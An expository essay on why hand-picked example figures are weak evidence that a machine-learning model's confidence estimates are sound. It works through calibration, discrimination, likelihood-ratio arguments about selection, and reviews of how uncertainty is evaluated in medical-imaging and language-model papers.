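# Hand-picked examples as evidence for a model's uncertainty estimates

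## What it means for a model's confidence to be sound

Many machine-learning models indicate how likely each of their answers is to be right. Researchers call this indication the model's confidence, whether it is a number, such as 90%, or a phrase, such as "I'm fairly sure". People who build, sell or write about models often illustrate it with a few examples. A typical figure shows four photographs. The model labelled two sharp ones correctly, with 99% confidence, and two blurred ones incorrectly, with 40% confidence. According to the caption, the model "knows when it does not know".

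Such a figure is a showcase, meaning a small set of predictions that someone picked after seeing the results, to illustrate how a model's confidence behaves. The pool is all the predictions that person could have picked from. For example, the pool may be a model's predictions on a test set of ten thousand images, of which the reader sees four.

A caption can change what an example appears to show. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, to locate the Togetsukyo bridge in Kyoto from a photograph and then from five increasingly blurred copies. The answers went from the name of the bridge to "Kyoto, Japan" and then to Lake Como in Italy, while the stated confidence ranged from 90% down to 60%. The original caption notes that answers and confidence both degrade as the blur increases. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) reprinted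 the figure in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* and added that "confidence does not signal answer correctness". Both captions are defensible, because the confidence fell but was still at least 60% when the model placed the bridge in Italy.

Choosing between the captions requires a definition of sound confidence. A model's confidence is sound if it matches how often the answers are right, separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and does both on the cases where people will use the model.

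### The forms confidence takes

An image classifier assigns a probability to every label on its list, and its confidence is usually the probability of the top label. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate a limitation of this approach with a program that reads handwritten zip codes. The program must divide 100% among the ten digits, even if the page shows a splattered bug, because it has no "none of the above" option. A high probability for one digit may therefore mean only that the other nine fit worse.

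If the answer is a number, the model can give a range. A forecast that tomorrow's maximum will be between 83 and 85 °F is more confident than one of 82 to 88 °F, if the model gives both a 95% chance of being right. If the answer is a label, the model can return a set of candidates ("husky or malamute"), and a longer set means less confidence. A model that labels every point of a scene can produce a map of its uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro's notes reproduce one for road scenes, which shows more uncertainty for the kinds of object with few training examples.

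Chatbots can state their confidence in their replies. Borszukovszki and colleagues, for example, asked for an answer followed by a percentage in brackets. A chatbot can also abstain, for example by replying that it does not know. Abstention allows only two levels of confidence, and it complicates scoring. Borszukovszki and colleagues counted a refusal as neither right nor wrong, so a model that refused the hardest images avoided the errors it would have made on them.

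### Calibration and coverage

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right, and the same should hold at other levels. If fewer are right, the model is overconfident. Rudner and Toner use the example of a program that looks for disease in eye scans. Half of the scans it gives a 50% chance of disease should turn out to be diseased, and so should eight in ten of those it gives an 80% chance. The exact number matters because a doctor would probably treat a patient with a 30% chance of disease differently from one with a 0.1% chance, though neither scan counts as "likely diseased".

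A well-calibrated model gets two in five of its 40% answers right. Both 40% answers in the four-photograph showcase were wrong, which the reader takes as a point in the model's favour. But if every 40% answer in the pool were wrong, the model would be badly calibrated at that level. A showcase of good calibration ought to include some blurred photographs that the model got right.

Coverage applies the same idea to ranges and sets. It is the share of cases in which the range or set contains the true answer. A model's 95% ranges should contain the day's actual maximum on about 95 days in 100. When Borszukovszki and colleagues asked three models to count things in 13 difficult photographs (such as a flock of some 250 birds) and give 95% ranges, the ranges mostly contained the true number less than 25% of the time. Often the best guess was reasonably close but the range around it was far too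 narrow. A coverage figure means little without the width of the ranges, because a range from minus infinity to plus infinity, which Valdenegro-Toro calls uninformative, always contains the truth.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers. The usual measure is AUROC, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. AUROC is 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 when confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

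Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to every right answer and 60% to every wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, but its calibration is poor because the 70% answers are always right and the 60% answers are always wrong. A model that gives 80% to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. A user can expect 20 errors in every 100 answers but can't tell which ones they are. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant 60% and extends it to chatbots. A chatbot that hedges every answer equally may convey its error rate correctly without helping the reader tell which answers to trust.

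*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) describes a model close to the constant one. Ferdous tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, on 100 photographs of food with four possible labels each, using the clean photographs and 18 degraded versions of the set. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. It was right on 99% of the clean photographs, so its confidence looks respectable on a calibration plot, but the AUROC was 0.49. That figure is weak evidence by itself because it rests on a single wrong answer. But on photographs that had been heavily shrunk and enlarged again, where eight answers were wrong, the AUROC was 0.50. Ferdous concedes that the prompt may have encouraged the stock reply. The probabilities that the model assigned internally to the words of its answers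 did far better, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.95 on the same two sets. A caption about "the model's confidence" should therefore specify whether it means stated confidence or these internal probabilities.

The opposite case, in which forecasts sort cases well but give inaccurate probabilities, is familiar from weather forecasting. The table covers 346 rain forecasts for the Finnish city of Tampere, from workshop material of the European weather centre ECMWF (2007).

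| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Times it rained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31 | 1 | 3% |
| 10% | 53 | 5 | 9% |
| 20% | 67 | 7 | 10% |
| 30% | 39 | 7 | 18% |
| 40% | 38 | 12 | 32% |
| 50% | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| 60% | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| 70% | 30 | 14 | 47% |
| 80% | 31 | 15 | 48% |
| 90% | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 100% | 7 | 6 | 86% |

When the forecast for Tampere gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained slightly less than half the time. Rain still became more frequent as the forecast probability rose, except for a small dip in the middle. Across all pairs of one wet day and one dry day, the wet day had the higher forecast about 77% of the time.

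Bad numbers are the easier of these two faults to repair. Anyone who has the Tampere records can learn to read "80%" as "about even". If the confidence is constant, no rereading can separate right answers from wrong ones. Ferdous tried a standard rescaling fitted on clean photographs. It cut the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean photographs, but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light.

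Most models' confidence falls somewhere between a constant and a perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones, so a model that abstains to avoid errors also withholds correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71, a value within or near the range they found in published work on factual questions. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. A good calibration score does not rule out such losses. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of reading confidence from language models, with calibration errors between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to rank. Yet one of the three was more than twice as good as another at sorting answers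 into groups with different success rates, though the comparison used somewhat different questions for each.

### Why one outcome cannot test a stated 80%

A photograph either shows a cat or does not, whatever confidence a model assigns. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains the difference between a confidence of 60% and one of 90% by what happens over many predictions. We expect roughly 60 of 100 events predicted at 60% to happen, and roughly 90 of 100 predicted at 90%. The confidence therefore describes a group of cases, even though the model attaches it to one.

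Suppose a model labels a photograph "cat" at 80% confidence, and it is a cat. A calibrated model would be right in four out of five such cases, but an overconfident model might still be right in half of them, so one correct label doesn't show that the model is calibrated. If the photograph shows a fox instead, the error doesn't prove a fault, because a calibrated model gets one in five such answers wrong. UCAR (2018), an American atmospheric research consortium, states the rule in a forecasting tutorial: "You cannot verify a probabilistic forecast with a single observation." Forecasts of 0% and 100% are exceptions, because a single contrary outcome refutes them. One dry day is enough to refute a 100% forecast of rain, as happened in Tampere.

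A single case may not have a true probability that better instruments could find. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates why with two imagined worlds. In one, the chance of rain is one half every day. In the other, God chose the wet days at random before the start of time, so each day's chance is either 0 or 1. No record of wet and dry days could tell the two worlds apart. Data can still refute averages. If a model implies an average probability of 80% for a large group of cases and the outcome occurs in only half of them, the model is wrong about that group.

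Whether a forecaster is calibrated can depend on which group of forecasts is checked. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain. Another announces 100% or 0% and is always right. Both are calibrated over the whole year. But a check of only every second day would cover either all rainy days or all dry ones, and the first forecaster's 50% would be miscalibrated.

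The same thing happens with real models, which is why soundness has to refer to the cases of actual use. In severe low light, Qwen2-VL-2B was right on 22% of Ferdous's photographs, slightly worse than guessing among four labels, but its average stated confidence was 87%. Across all 19 conditions pooled, its accuracy was somewhere between 84% and 96%, so a constant confidence just under 90% seems about right. That confidence is far too high for someone who photographs food in dark restaurants. Rudner and Toner warn that a model calibrated on one kind of data is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on data that differ meaningfully from its training set.

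### "Sometimes" and "usually"

The caption "knows when it does not know" combines two claims. The first is that the model sometimes behaves well, giving high confidence to some right answers and low confidence to some wrong ones. This is an existence claim, and one genuine example of each kind proves it. The second is that the model usually behaves this way. This is a frequency claim about a share of the pool, and a few examples do not show how large that share is, especially when the person who chose them had already seen the results.

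The Australian weather research body CAWCR makes a similar distinction when checking forecasts, separating the question "does it look right?" from "how accurate was it?". Hand-picked examples address the first question, but most readers care more about accuracy, because a person deciding whether to rely on a model wants to know how it will do on photographs that are not in the figure.

A single example can also prove that a model makes confident errors, which are wrong answers given with high confidence. Borszukovszki and colleagues open their paper with a photograph of a sheep. Asked what was on the sheep, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, correctly answered "Tag on ear" with 95% confidence. On a noisier copy, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. This pair of pictures proves that confident errors occur, but not how common they are. It is compatible with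 the four reassuring photographs, because the same model could produce both sets of results.

In an example from his notes, Valdenegro-Toro trained a small network to read handwritten digits and then gave it pictures of clothing, which it could not label correctly because it had only digits to choose from. When a random garment was compared with a random digit, the garment had the higher uncertainty about 97% of the time. The notes also show the extremes from both sets. Someone could pick clean digits with very low uncertainty and garments with very high uncertainty, and make a figure suggesting that the network's uncertainty reliably rises on images it can't label. Someone could also pick malformed digits with high uncertainty and garments that the network labeled as digits with hardly any uncertainty, and make a figure suggesting the opposite. Neither figure would contain a false statement,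 but readers couldn't work out the 97% from either.

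## The probability argument: a good showcase can be found either way

Statisticians often measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. If a medical test comes out positive for 90% of people with a disease and 9% of people without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10 and multiplies the odds that the patient has the disease by ten. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, reprints a scale adapted from Harold Jeffreys that labels evidence with a ratio between 1 and 3 "anecdotal", from 3 to 10 moderate, from 10 to 30 strong, and from 30 to 100 very strong.

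When an author picks six predictions for a showcase after seeing the results, the reader learns only that the author could find six that came out well. This is often almost certain, whether or not the model's confidence is any good. Readers can easily miss this because they naturally reason from the success of the six predictions in front of them.

### Two models and one figure

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 80% right. Model A's confidence is informative, with 98% of its 50 surest answers right and 60% of its 50 least sure answers wrong. Model B assigns confidence at random, so about 80% of its 50 surest answers are right and about 20% of its 50 least sure answers are wrong. An author wants a figure showing three sure, correct answers beside three unsure, wrong ones, and looks for them in each model's two groups of 50.

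With model A, the author can choose among 49 sure-and-right answers and 30 unsure-and-wrong ones. With model B there are about 40 of the first kind and 10 of the second, which is still plenty. In practice the search fails only if fewer than three of B's 50 least sure answers happen to be wrong. The probability of that is

0.8⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.2² × 0.8⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0013,

where the terms stand for no errors, one error and two errors. The author can therefore make the figure for B with probability 0.999, and for A with practical certainty. The likelihood ratio is about 1.001. A reader who thought A and B equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of A at 50.03%.

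Suppose the author instead draws three answers at random from each group and prints all six. The probability that all six come out well is 0.98³ × 0.6³ ≈ 0.203 for A and 0.8³ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.0041 for B. (Treating the draws as independent makes only a slight difference.) The ratio is about 50, which is "very strong" on Jeffreys's scale and raises the same reader's confidence in A from 50% to 98%.

The printed figure could be identical in both cases, including the six questions. A reader who assigns a ratio of 50 to a hand-picked figure is wrongly using the formula for a random draw.

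### The size of the pool

Hand-picking weakens the evidence so much here because each group contains far more answers than are needed for the figure. The table keeps the percentages of A and B fixed and varies the number of answers in each group.

| Answers in each group | Chance that A can supply the figure | Chance that B can supply it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 50 |
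| 5 | 0.68 | 0.055 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.001 |

With three answers in each group, the author has no choice about which to show, so a hand-picked figure is as good as a random one. With ten, B has enough errors among its least sure answers only about a third of the time, and the figure favours A by about 3 to 1. With thirty, the figure barely favours A. An author who picks four photographs from a test set of ten thousand probably has far more to choose from than in the last row.

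A longer showcase can make up for some of this if the pool stays the same. Among B's 50 least sure answers, the author can find ten errors with probability 0.56 but fifteen with probability only 0.06, because only about ten errors are expected there. Fifteen errors would favour A by about 16 to 1. A bigger pool cancels this gain. With B, the author can find three errors in a group of 20 with probability 0.79 and thirty in a group of 200 with probability 0.97, although the showcase is 15% of the group in both cases.

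Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, proved similar results for a related problem, where a researcher tries a new algorithm on many data sets and reports only some of them. If the algorithm brings no improvement, each data set still has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" improvement at the usual threshold. A researcher who is free to report only the best of N data sets can therefore claim a significant improvement with probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 40% for ten data sets and 92% for fifty. Requiring the researcher to report more data sets makes the false claim easier, as long as they can still leave out clearly more than half, because the average of the selected results stays high while the average needed for significance falls.

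Komiyama and Maehara also tried hand-picking on real data. Across 66 classification data sets, gradient-boosted trees beat logistic regression, a simpler method, on average. By reporting only the five data sets most favourable to logistic regression, they could make it appear better, with a p-value of 0.0026. A comparison with five data sets drawn at random revealed the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials. They also describe a corrected p-value that allows for hand-picking, but calculating it requires knowing how many data sets the researcher chose from, which outsiders can seldom work out. Readers of a showcase have the same difficulty if the author doesn't describe the pool the examples came from.

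### Would a useless model have any good examples?

Worthless confidence estimates can still produce such clean examples, as Model B shows. B answers four questions in five correctly, so most of its highest-confidence answers are right, and so are most of its lowest-confidence ones. Its errors fall anywhere in the range of confidence, and those that happen to fall at the bottom make its low confidence look justified.

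Even a model that is wrong more often when it is surer can often supply a good showcase. A hypothetical model C is also right 80% of the time, but it makes errors in 40% of its 50 surest answers and only 5% of its 50 least sure. Anyone who relied on C's confidence would do worse than someone who ignored it. Yet an author would have a 0.46 probability of finding three errors among its 50 least sure answers, and would easily find three right answers among its 50 surest. A is only about twice as likely as C to supply the examples needed for the figure.

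The objection does have some force. A figure that shows one answer at 99% confidence and another at 40% proves that the model's confidence varies. A hand-picked figure can also be strong evidence when errors are rare. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 99% right, and assigns its confidence at random. The probability that its 50 least confident answers include three or more errors is only 0.014. If a second model is equally accurate, but most of its ten or so errors fall among its 50 least confident answers, an author could find three errors there almost every time. Even a hand-picked figure showing three such errors would therefore favour the second model by about 70 to 1. This advantage disappears in a larger pool. With 100,000 questions, random confidence would leave about 50 errors among the 5,000 least confident answers, far more than the three needed for the figure.

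### How the evidence reached the reader

Bacon made the basic point in the seventeenth century, when he retold Cicero's story of Diagoras the atheist in *Novum organum scientiarum*. Someone showed Diagoras pictures in a temple of people who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck, and asked whether he still denied the gods' power. Diagoras asked where the pictures were of those who had drowned. In Bacon's version, the drowned had made vows too, which makes them the right comparison. Only survivors commission pictures, and as long as some of the sailors who make vows survive, the temple will have pictures whether or not vows help. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

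Psychologists and probability theorists have studied the same problem through puzzles. In *Some Teasers Concerning Conditional Probabilities*, Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982) discuss puzzles about the probability that both of two objects have some property, given that at least one does. They stress that the answer depends on how the solver learned that at least one has it.

*Conditional Probabilities* (Falk, 1986) gives a version with three cards in a hat. One is blue on both sides, one is green on both sides, and one has a side of each colour. Someone draws a card blindly and puts it on the table, and the upper side is blue. The probability that the hidden side is also blue is 2/3, because the blue card has two blue sides that could have landed face up and the mixed card has only one. Most people say 1/2, because the green card is ruled out and two cards remain.

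In a second version, a friend draws a card at random, looks at both sides, and announces "there is a blue side" whenever that is true. The friend would always make this announcement for either the mixed card or the blue one, so the probability that both sides are blue is now 1/2. In both versions, the listener can rule out only the green card. A random draw of predictions is like the card that lands on the table. Someone choosing examples for a showcase is like the friend, who looks at everything first and reports blue whenever there is any.

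The statistician Glenn Shafer calls the missing element a protocol, which specifies what one may learn at each stage and under what conditions. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, restates a 1985 article's argument that revising a probability after learning something is legitimate only if a protocol had already listed that information as something one might learn.

An earlier paper, Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), illustrates this with three prisoners. Art knows that one of Art, Bob and Carl will be executed, and gives each a probability of 1/3. The guard may not reveal Art's fate but agrees to name one prisoner who will go free, and names Carl. If Art just crosses Carl off the list, Art's chance of execution rises to 1/2. It would also have risen to 1/2 if the guard had named Bob, so Art would have become more pessimistic whatever the guard said.

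Art's chance of execution depends on how the guard chooses between the other two names when Art is the one to die. If the guard picks either name with equal probability, Art's chance stays at 1/3. If the guard always says "Carl" when possible, it is 1/2. If the guard says "Carl" only when there is no alternative, it is zero. Shafer argues that if Art knows nothing about the guard's habits, Art cannot make a good Bayesian argument. People who update on whatever they hear are open to paradox and "perhaps even to manipulation by those supplying the information".

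Bayesians commonly reply that people should condition on everything they have learned, including the fact that they learned it. Shafer answers that this already assumes a protocol, and that people often cannot supply one. His earlier paper allows that an argument without a protocol can still persuade if nobody chose the information with a systematic bias. The guard fails that condition by always giving an answer that leaves Art on the list, and an author who shows only successes also fails it.

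The reader of a showcase usually doesn't know the size of the pool, the selection rule, or what the author would have done if no good examples had turned up. The reader can still set rough limits on the ratio. For models A and B, it lies between 1 and 50, and a reader who knows that the test set was large can place it near 1.

### A test that the model could hardly fail

The philosopher Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion from a different school of statistics, which judges evidence by how often a method leads to error. Her *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) proposes, as a minimal requirement, that agreement with a claim is "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to find it and had little or no ability to find flaws in the claim. A claim passes a severe test only if it would probably have done worse had it been false.

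Suppose the claim that the confidence is informative is false, and the confidence is instead random, as in model B. The author would then have failed to get the figure about 0.1% of the time when hand-picking from groups of 50, 68% of the time with groups of ten, and 99.6% of the time with a random draw of six answers.

Mayo's example of a test without severity is the validation of a cancer prediction model by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 people signed up for clinical trials at Duke University that promised to use the model to match each patient's chemotherapy to the tumour. A student had warned that the developers validated the model only on the samples that fitted it best, after removing over half of the originals. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, applied the same methods but kept the training and test data separate, the predictions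 were no better than chance. Potti and Nevins's validation could hardly have revealed this.

Mayo also uses the severity requirement to criticise likelihood ratios. According to the likelihood principle, once the data are in, the ratio contains all the evidence the data provide about the competing hypotheses. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whom Mayo criticises in the 2025 article, accept that their ratio is the same whether or not the researcher kept collecting data until the result looked good. Mayo objects that a researcher who does this can always find strong evidence for a false claim.

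This dispute matters less for a showcase than it may seem. A researcher who stops at a convenient moment still reports all the data collected so far, whereas a showcase leaves out almost the whole pool of examples. Readers on either side can agree that the event they observed is the author's choice of examples, which has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A random draw has limits too. Mayo warns against comparing a claim with a single weak rival and ignoring the other possibilities. The six random answers favour A over B by 50 to 1, but a model D might get 90% of its surest answers right and half of its least sure answers wrong. All six would come out well for D with probability 0.09, so the same draw favours A over D by only about 2 to 1. The draw is good evidence that the confidence is better than random, but it doesn't show how much better, or whether the confidence is calibrated.

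### Selection without intent

None of these calculations involves the author's motives. Mayo defines a biasing selection effect by what the selection does to the test, and a well-meaning author's selection can have the same effect as a dishonest one's. Bacon wrote that people in general are moved more by affirmative instances than by negative ones, even when they take no delight or pride in the belief.

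An author who wants to explain what a model does will look for clear illustrations, and a confident answer that turned out wrong is a confusing illustration of reliable confidence. An author may also draw six answers at random, decide that they are "unrepresentative", and draw again. For model B, a single draw of six comes out well with probability 0.004, but at least one of 100 draws does so with probability 0.34. For model A, at least one of 100 draws is practically certain to come out well. Allowing 100 draws therefore lowers the likelihood ratio from 50 to about 3, even though the author can truthfully write that a computer picked the examples at random.

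### When chosen examples are informative

Selection sometimes adds information instead of destroying it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares two ways of judging an unknown quality, such as a student's ability, from a few noisy observations. In the first, the evaluator sees a random sample. In the second, an interested party collects more observations and shows the evaluator only the highest. The evaluator knows about this selection and how many observations were collected.

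Whether selected or random observations are better for the evaluator depends on the noise. If the noise is normal, selected observations are better. The best of ten draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the evaluator can subtract this known amount. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for a single random draw. Exponential noise has a longer upper tail, so the best of ten is sometimes extreme. Its standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.24, which makes selected observations worse for the evaluator. The same reasoning applies to exams. Under the right conditions, an exam is more informative if candidates may choose which questions to answer.

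A student's best score on ten tests still reflects ability, since an abler student's best tends to be higher than a weaker student's. This is hard to apply to a showcase of answers that are simply right or wrong, because no answer can be better than right. Even a model that is right only one time in five has an 89% chance of getting at least one of ten answers right.

A chosen example can be valuable under a different selection rule. Suppose the author reports the most confident error among all 1,000 answers, and it ranks 26th in confidence. The reader then knows that the 25 answers with the highest confidence were right and the next one was wrong. The probability of this outcome is 0.98²⁵ × 0.02 ≈ 0.012 for model A and 0.8²⁵ × 0.2 ≈ 0.00076 for model B. Because the reader knows both the rule and the pool, this single error favours A by about 16 to 1, even though the author chose it with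 full knowledge of the results. Six successes picked from groups of 50 barely favour A.

The benefit depends on that knowledge. In an earlier draft under the same title, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) state the benefit for selection that the evaluator anticipates, and treat uncertain and unanticipated selection separately. Real evaluators may not correctly allow for selection even when they can. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory test of this kind of model, participants playing the researcher behaved as the theory predicts, but those playing the evaluator deviated from it significantly.

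### One confident error is enough to refute "never"

A counterexample is valid even if it was hand-picked. If a company claims that its model is never wrong at 99% confidence, one error at that level disproves the claim. This holds even if a critic searched a million answers to find the error, because if the claim were true, there would have been none to find. An easy case makes the best counterexample because it also disproves the fallback claim that the model is never confidently wrong on easy cases. Bacon likewise wrote that negative instances have more force than affirmative ones in deciding whether a general principle is true, although people are more impressed by affirmative ones.

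As with the noisy photograph of the sheep, one error does not show how common such errors are. Mayo discusses an example in which van Dongen and colleagues treat one white swan as strong evidence that 90% of swans are white. The swan refutes the rival hypothesis that all swans are black, so the likelihood ratio is infinite. But one might also see a white swan if 30% of swans were white, and seeing one does little to rule that out.

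Critics who want to show that confident errors are common must therefore do the same calculation as admirers, though their examples can be stronger evidence. The probability of finding at least three errors among a model's 50 surest answers is 0.999 for B but only 0.08 for A. Three such errors therefore favor B over A by about 13 to 1, even if the critic hand-picked them, because confident errors are rare when confidence is informative. A larger pool can remove this advantage. If A answers 10,000 questions and keeps the same error rate among its 500 surest answers, about ten of those will be wrong, and the critic can find three with probability above 0.99, which makes the critic's showcase as weak as the admirer's.

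## How often confidence is defended by example, in papers and in public

Researchers who propose a way of estimating a model's uncertainty can measure how well it works over a whole test set, or they can show a few example images. *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) covers 130 papers on medical image analysis published between 2015 and June 2022. In each paper, a neural network classified images or segmented them (outlined organs and tumours), and also estimated its own uncertainty. An appendix sorts the papers by how the estimates were evaluated.

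| Protocol | What the researchers check | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative assessment | Whether the uncertainty looks sensible, or helps with another task | 44 |
| Rejection | Whether performance rises when they discard the most uncertain predictions | 29 |
| Calibration | Whether confidence matches the frequency of right answers | 22 |
| Misclassification detection | Whether uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones | 20 |
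| Quality control | Whether an image's overall uncertainty tracks the quality of its segmentation | 18 |
| Label distribution | Whether the model's outlines vary in the way that several experts' outlines do | 14 |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Whether uncertainty is higher for images unlike the training data | 7 |

About a third of the 130 papers are listed under qualitative assessment, twice as many as under calibration. Papers can appear in several rows, and the label-distribution row repeats one citation.

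"Qualitative assessment" covers two practices. Usually, researchers look at the cases that the model marked as certain or uncertain and judge whether a human would agree. Sometimes they instead show that the estimates improve something else, for example by helping to select images for further training. This can involve careful measurement, though not of the confidence itself. So not all 44 papers relied on hand-picked examples. The appendix doesn't record how researchers chose their images, so even the papers that relied on visual inspection may have included random ones.

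An uncertainty map can also look right when the model's confidence is unsound. Suppose a model outlines a tumour with a blurred edge, and its map shows high uncertainty along that edge. The map looks right because a radiologist would find the edge difficult too. But the model may have drawn the edge correctly and missed a second tumour in an area that the map shows as certain. Finding that error requires comparing the map with the correct outline.

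Lambert and colleagues attribute the popularity of visual checks to the lack of a "true" uncertainty to compare the estimates with. This makes it hard to check the estimate for a single image, but tests of rejection, calibration, misclassification detection and quality control need only the correct labels or outlines. All 130 papers used supervised learning, which requires such labels for training, so most researchers could probably have run at least one of these tests.

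Nearly all of the 44 papers appear in no other row, which suggests that the reviewers used the heading mainly for papers without a numerical test of the uncertainty, rather than for every paper with example images. A 2021 study by Balagopal and colleagues, on planning radiotherapy after prostate surgery, supports this reading. Lambert and colleagues list it only under quality control, but Wahid, Kaffey and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence uncertainty quantification in radiotherapy applications*, classify it as having both quantitative and qualitative tests. Example images were therefore probably much more common than the figure of 44 suggests, but often had statistics beside them.

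Forty-six papers tested discrimination through rejection, misclassification detection or both, and only 11 of them also tested calibration. Only one of the 11, a study by Thagaard and colleagues of metastasis detection in tissue samples, also checked how the model's uncertainty responded to unfamiliar images.

### Two influential early figures

Many of these papers used methods that became known partly through memorable pictures. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani published one such method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016). Dropout switches off random parts of a neural network during training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the network makes predictions and running the same input many times. If the answers vary a lot from run to run, the network is uncertain. Lambert and colleagues found this method in 83 of the 199 uncertainty models in their collection, far more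 than any other.

The figure shows twelve images of a handwritten 1, rotated in steps. The network labelled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Over 100 runs, its outputs for the images it called 5 were widely scattered, so a user could have seen that the label was doubtful. The figure explains the method very well, but it follows a single digit, so readers can't tell from it how often the outputs scatter when the network is wrong.

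The same paper also reported results over whole test sets. Gal and Ghahramani compared their dropout method with two earlier ones on ten data sets by average error and log-likelihood, a score that penalises a model heavily for being confident and wrong. Dropout did better on nearly all of them. The tests involved predicting numbers, such as house prices, so they supported the method in general but not the image classifier's behaviour in the figure.

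Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) opens with street scenes in which a network has labelled every pixel. Beside each scene are two maps, one for uncertainty from noise in the data and one for uncertainty from the model's limited knowledge. In one scene the network mislabels a footpath, and the second map shows high uncertainty there. Such an example would be persuasive on its own, but Kendall and Gal also tested their uncertainty estimates by plotting calibration over the test data and showing that precision fell as they included more uncertain pixels.

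Alongside their examples of the rotated digit and the footpath, both papers gave evidence that let readers judge how well the method worked. Someone who remembers or copies only the example misses that evidence.

### What later reviewers counted

Lambert and colleagues' figures cover medical imaging up to mid-2022. Wahid and colleagues reviewed 56 studies of uncertainty in radiotherapy, published up to January 2024, and found that 52% combined quantitative and qualitative tests. Their table lists 29 studies from 2021 or earlier, roughly the period Lambert and colleagues covered. Of these, 17 used both kinds of test, ten used only quantitative tests and two used only qualitative tests.

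Two in 29 is 7%, compared with about a third in the earlier review. The reviews cover different fields and may use different definitions. If a study reports how much its uncertainty estimates improved a segmentation, one reviewer could call it quantitative because it gives a number, while Lambert and colleagues' definition would make it qualitative. The share of papers that rely on inspection alone could therefore be much smaller than a third, and the exact figure depends on what the reviewer counts as a test.

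The two reviews' figures are closer for calibration. It made up 19% of the uses of uncertainty that Wahid and colleagues recorded, and 17% of the papers Lambert and colleagues reviewed tested it. Wahid and colleagues suspect that some researchers assume their model's outputs are already calibrated. They also note that researchers often estimate uncertainty to increase clinicians' trust, yet none of the 56 studies tested how the estimates affected clinicians' trust or decisions.

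Medical imaging papers that are not specifically about uncertainty report calibration even less often. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined the classification and segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. Only 3.3% of the classification papers, or about four, reported a calibration error. More than half reported an area under the curve, but in such papers this usually measures how well a model separates diseased patients from healthy ones, not right answers from wrong ones.

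The size of the test sets in these papers also indicates how much choice an author has when picking examples. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. Wahid and colleagues found a median of only 25 test patients in radiotherapy, but one patient's scan contains many slices, and an author can print the slice that shows the method at its best. The calculations for models A and B showed that even a few dozen suitable cases to choose from can make a chosen example almost worthless as evidence.

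Research on language models looks more quantitative. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) examined 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published from 2020 to 2026 in the main archive for computational linguistics. About 60% reported AUROC, and calibration measures were also popular. However, Ilia and Aziz left out papers with a "very specific, unique or unconventional evaluation method", which would probably exclude any that relied on examples alone, so their figures don't show how many researchers use no statistics.

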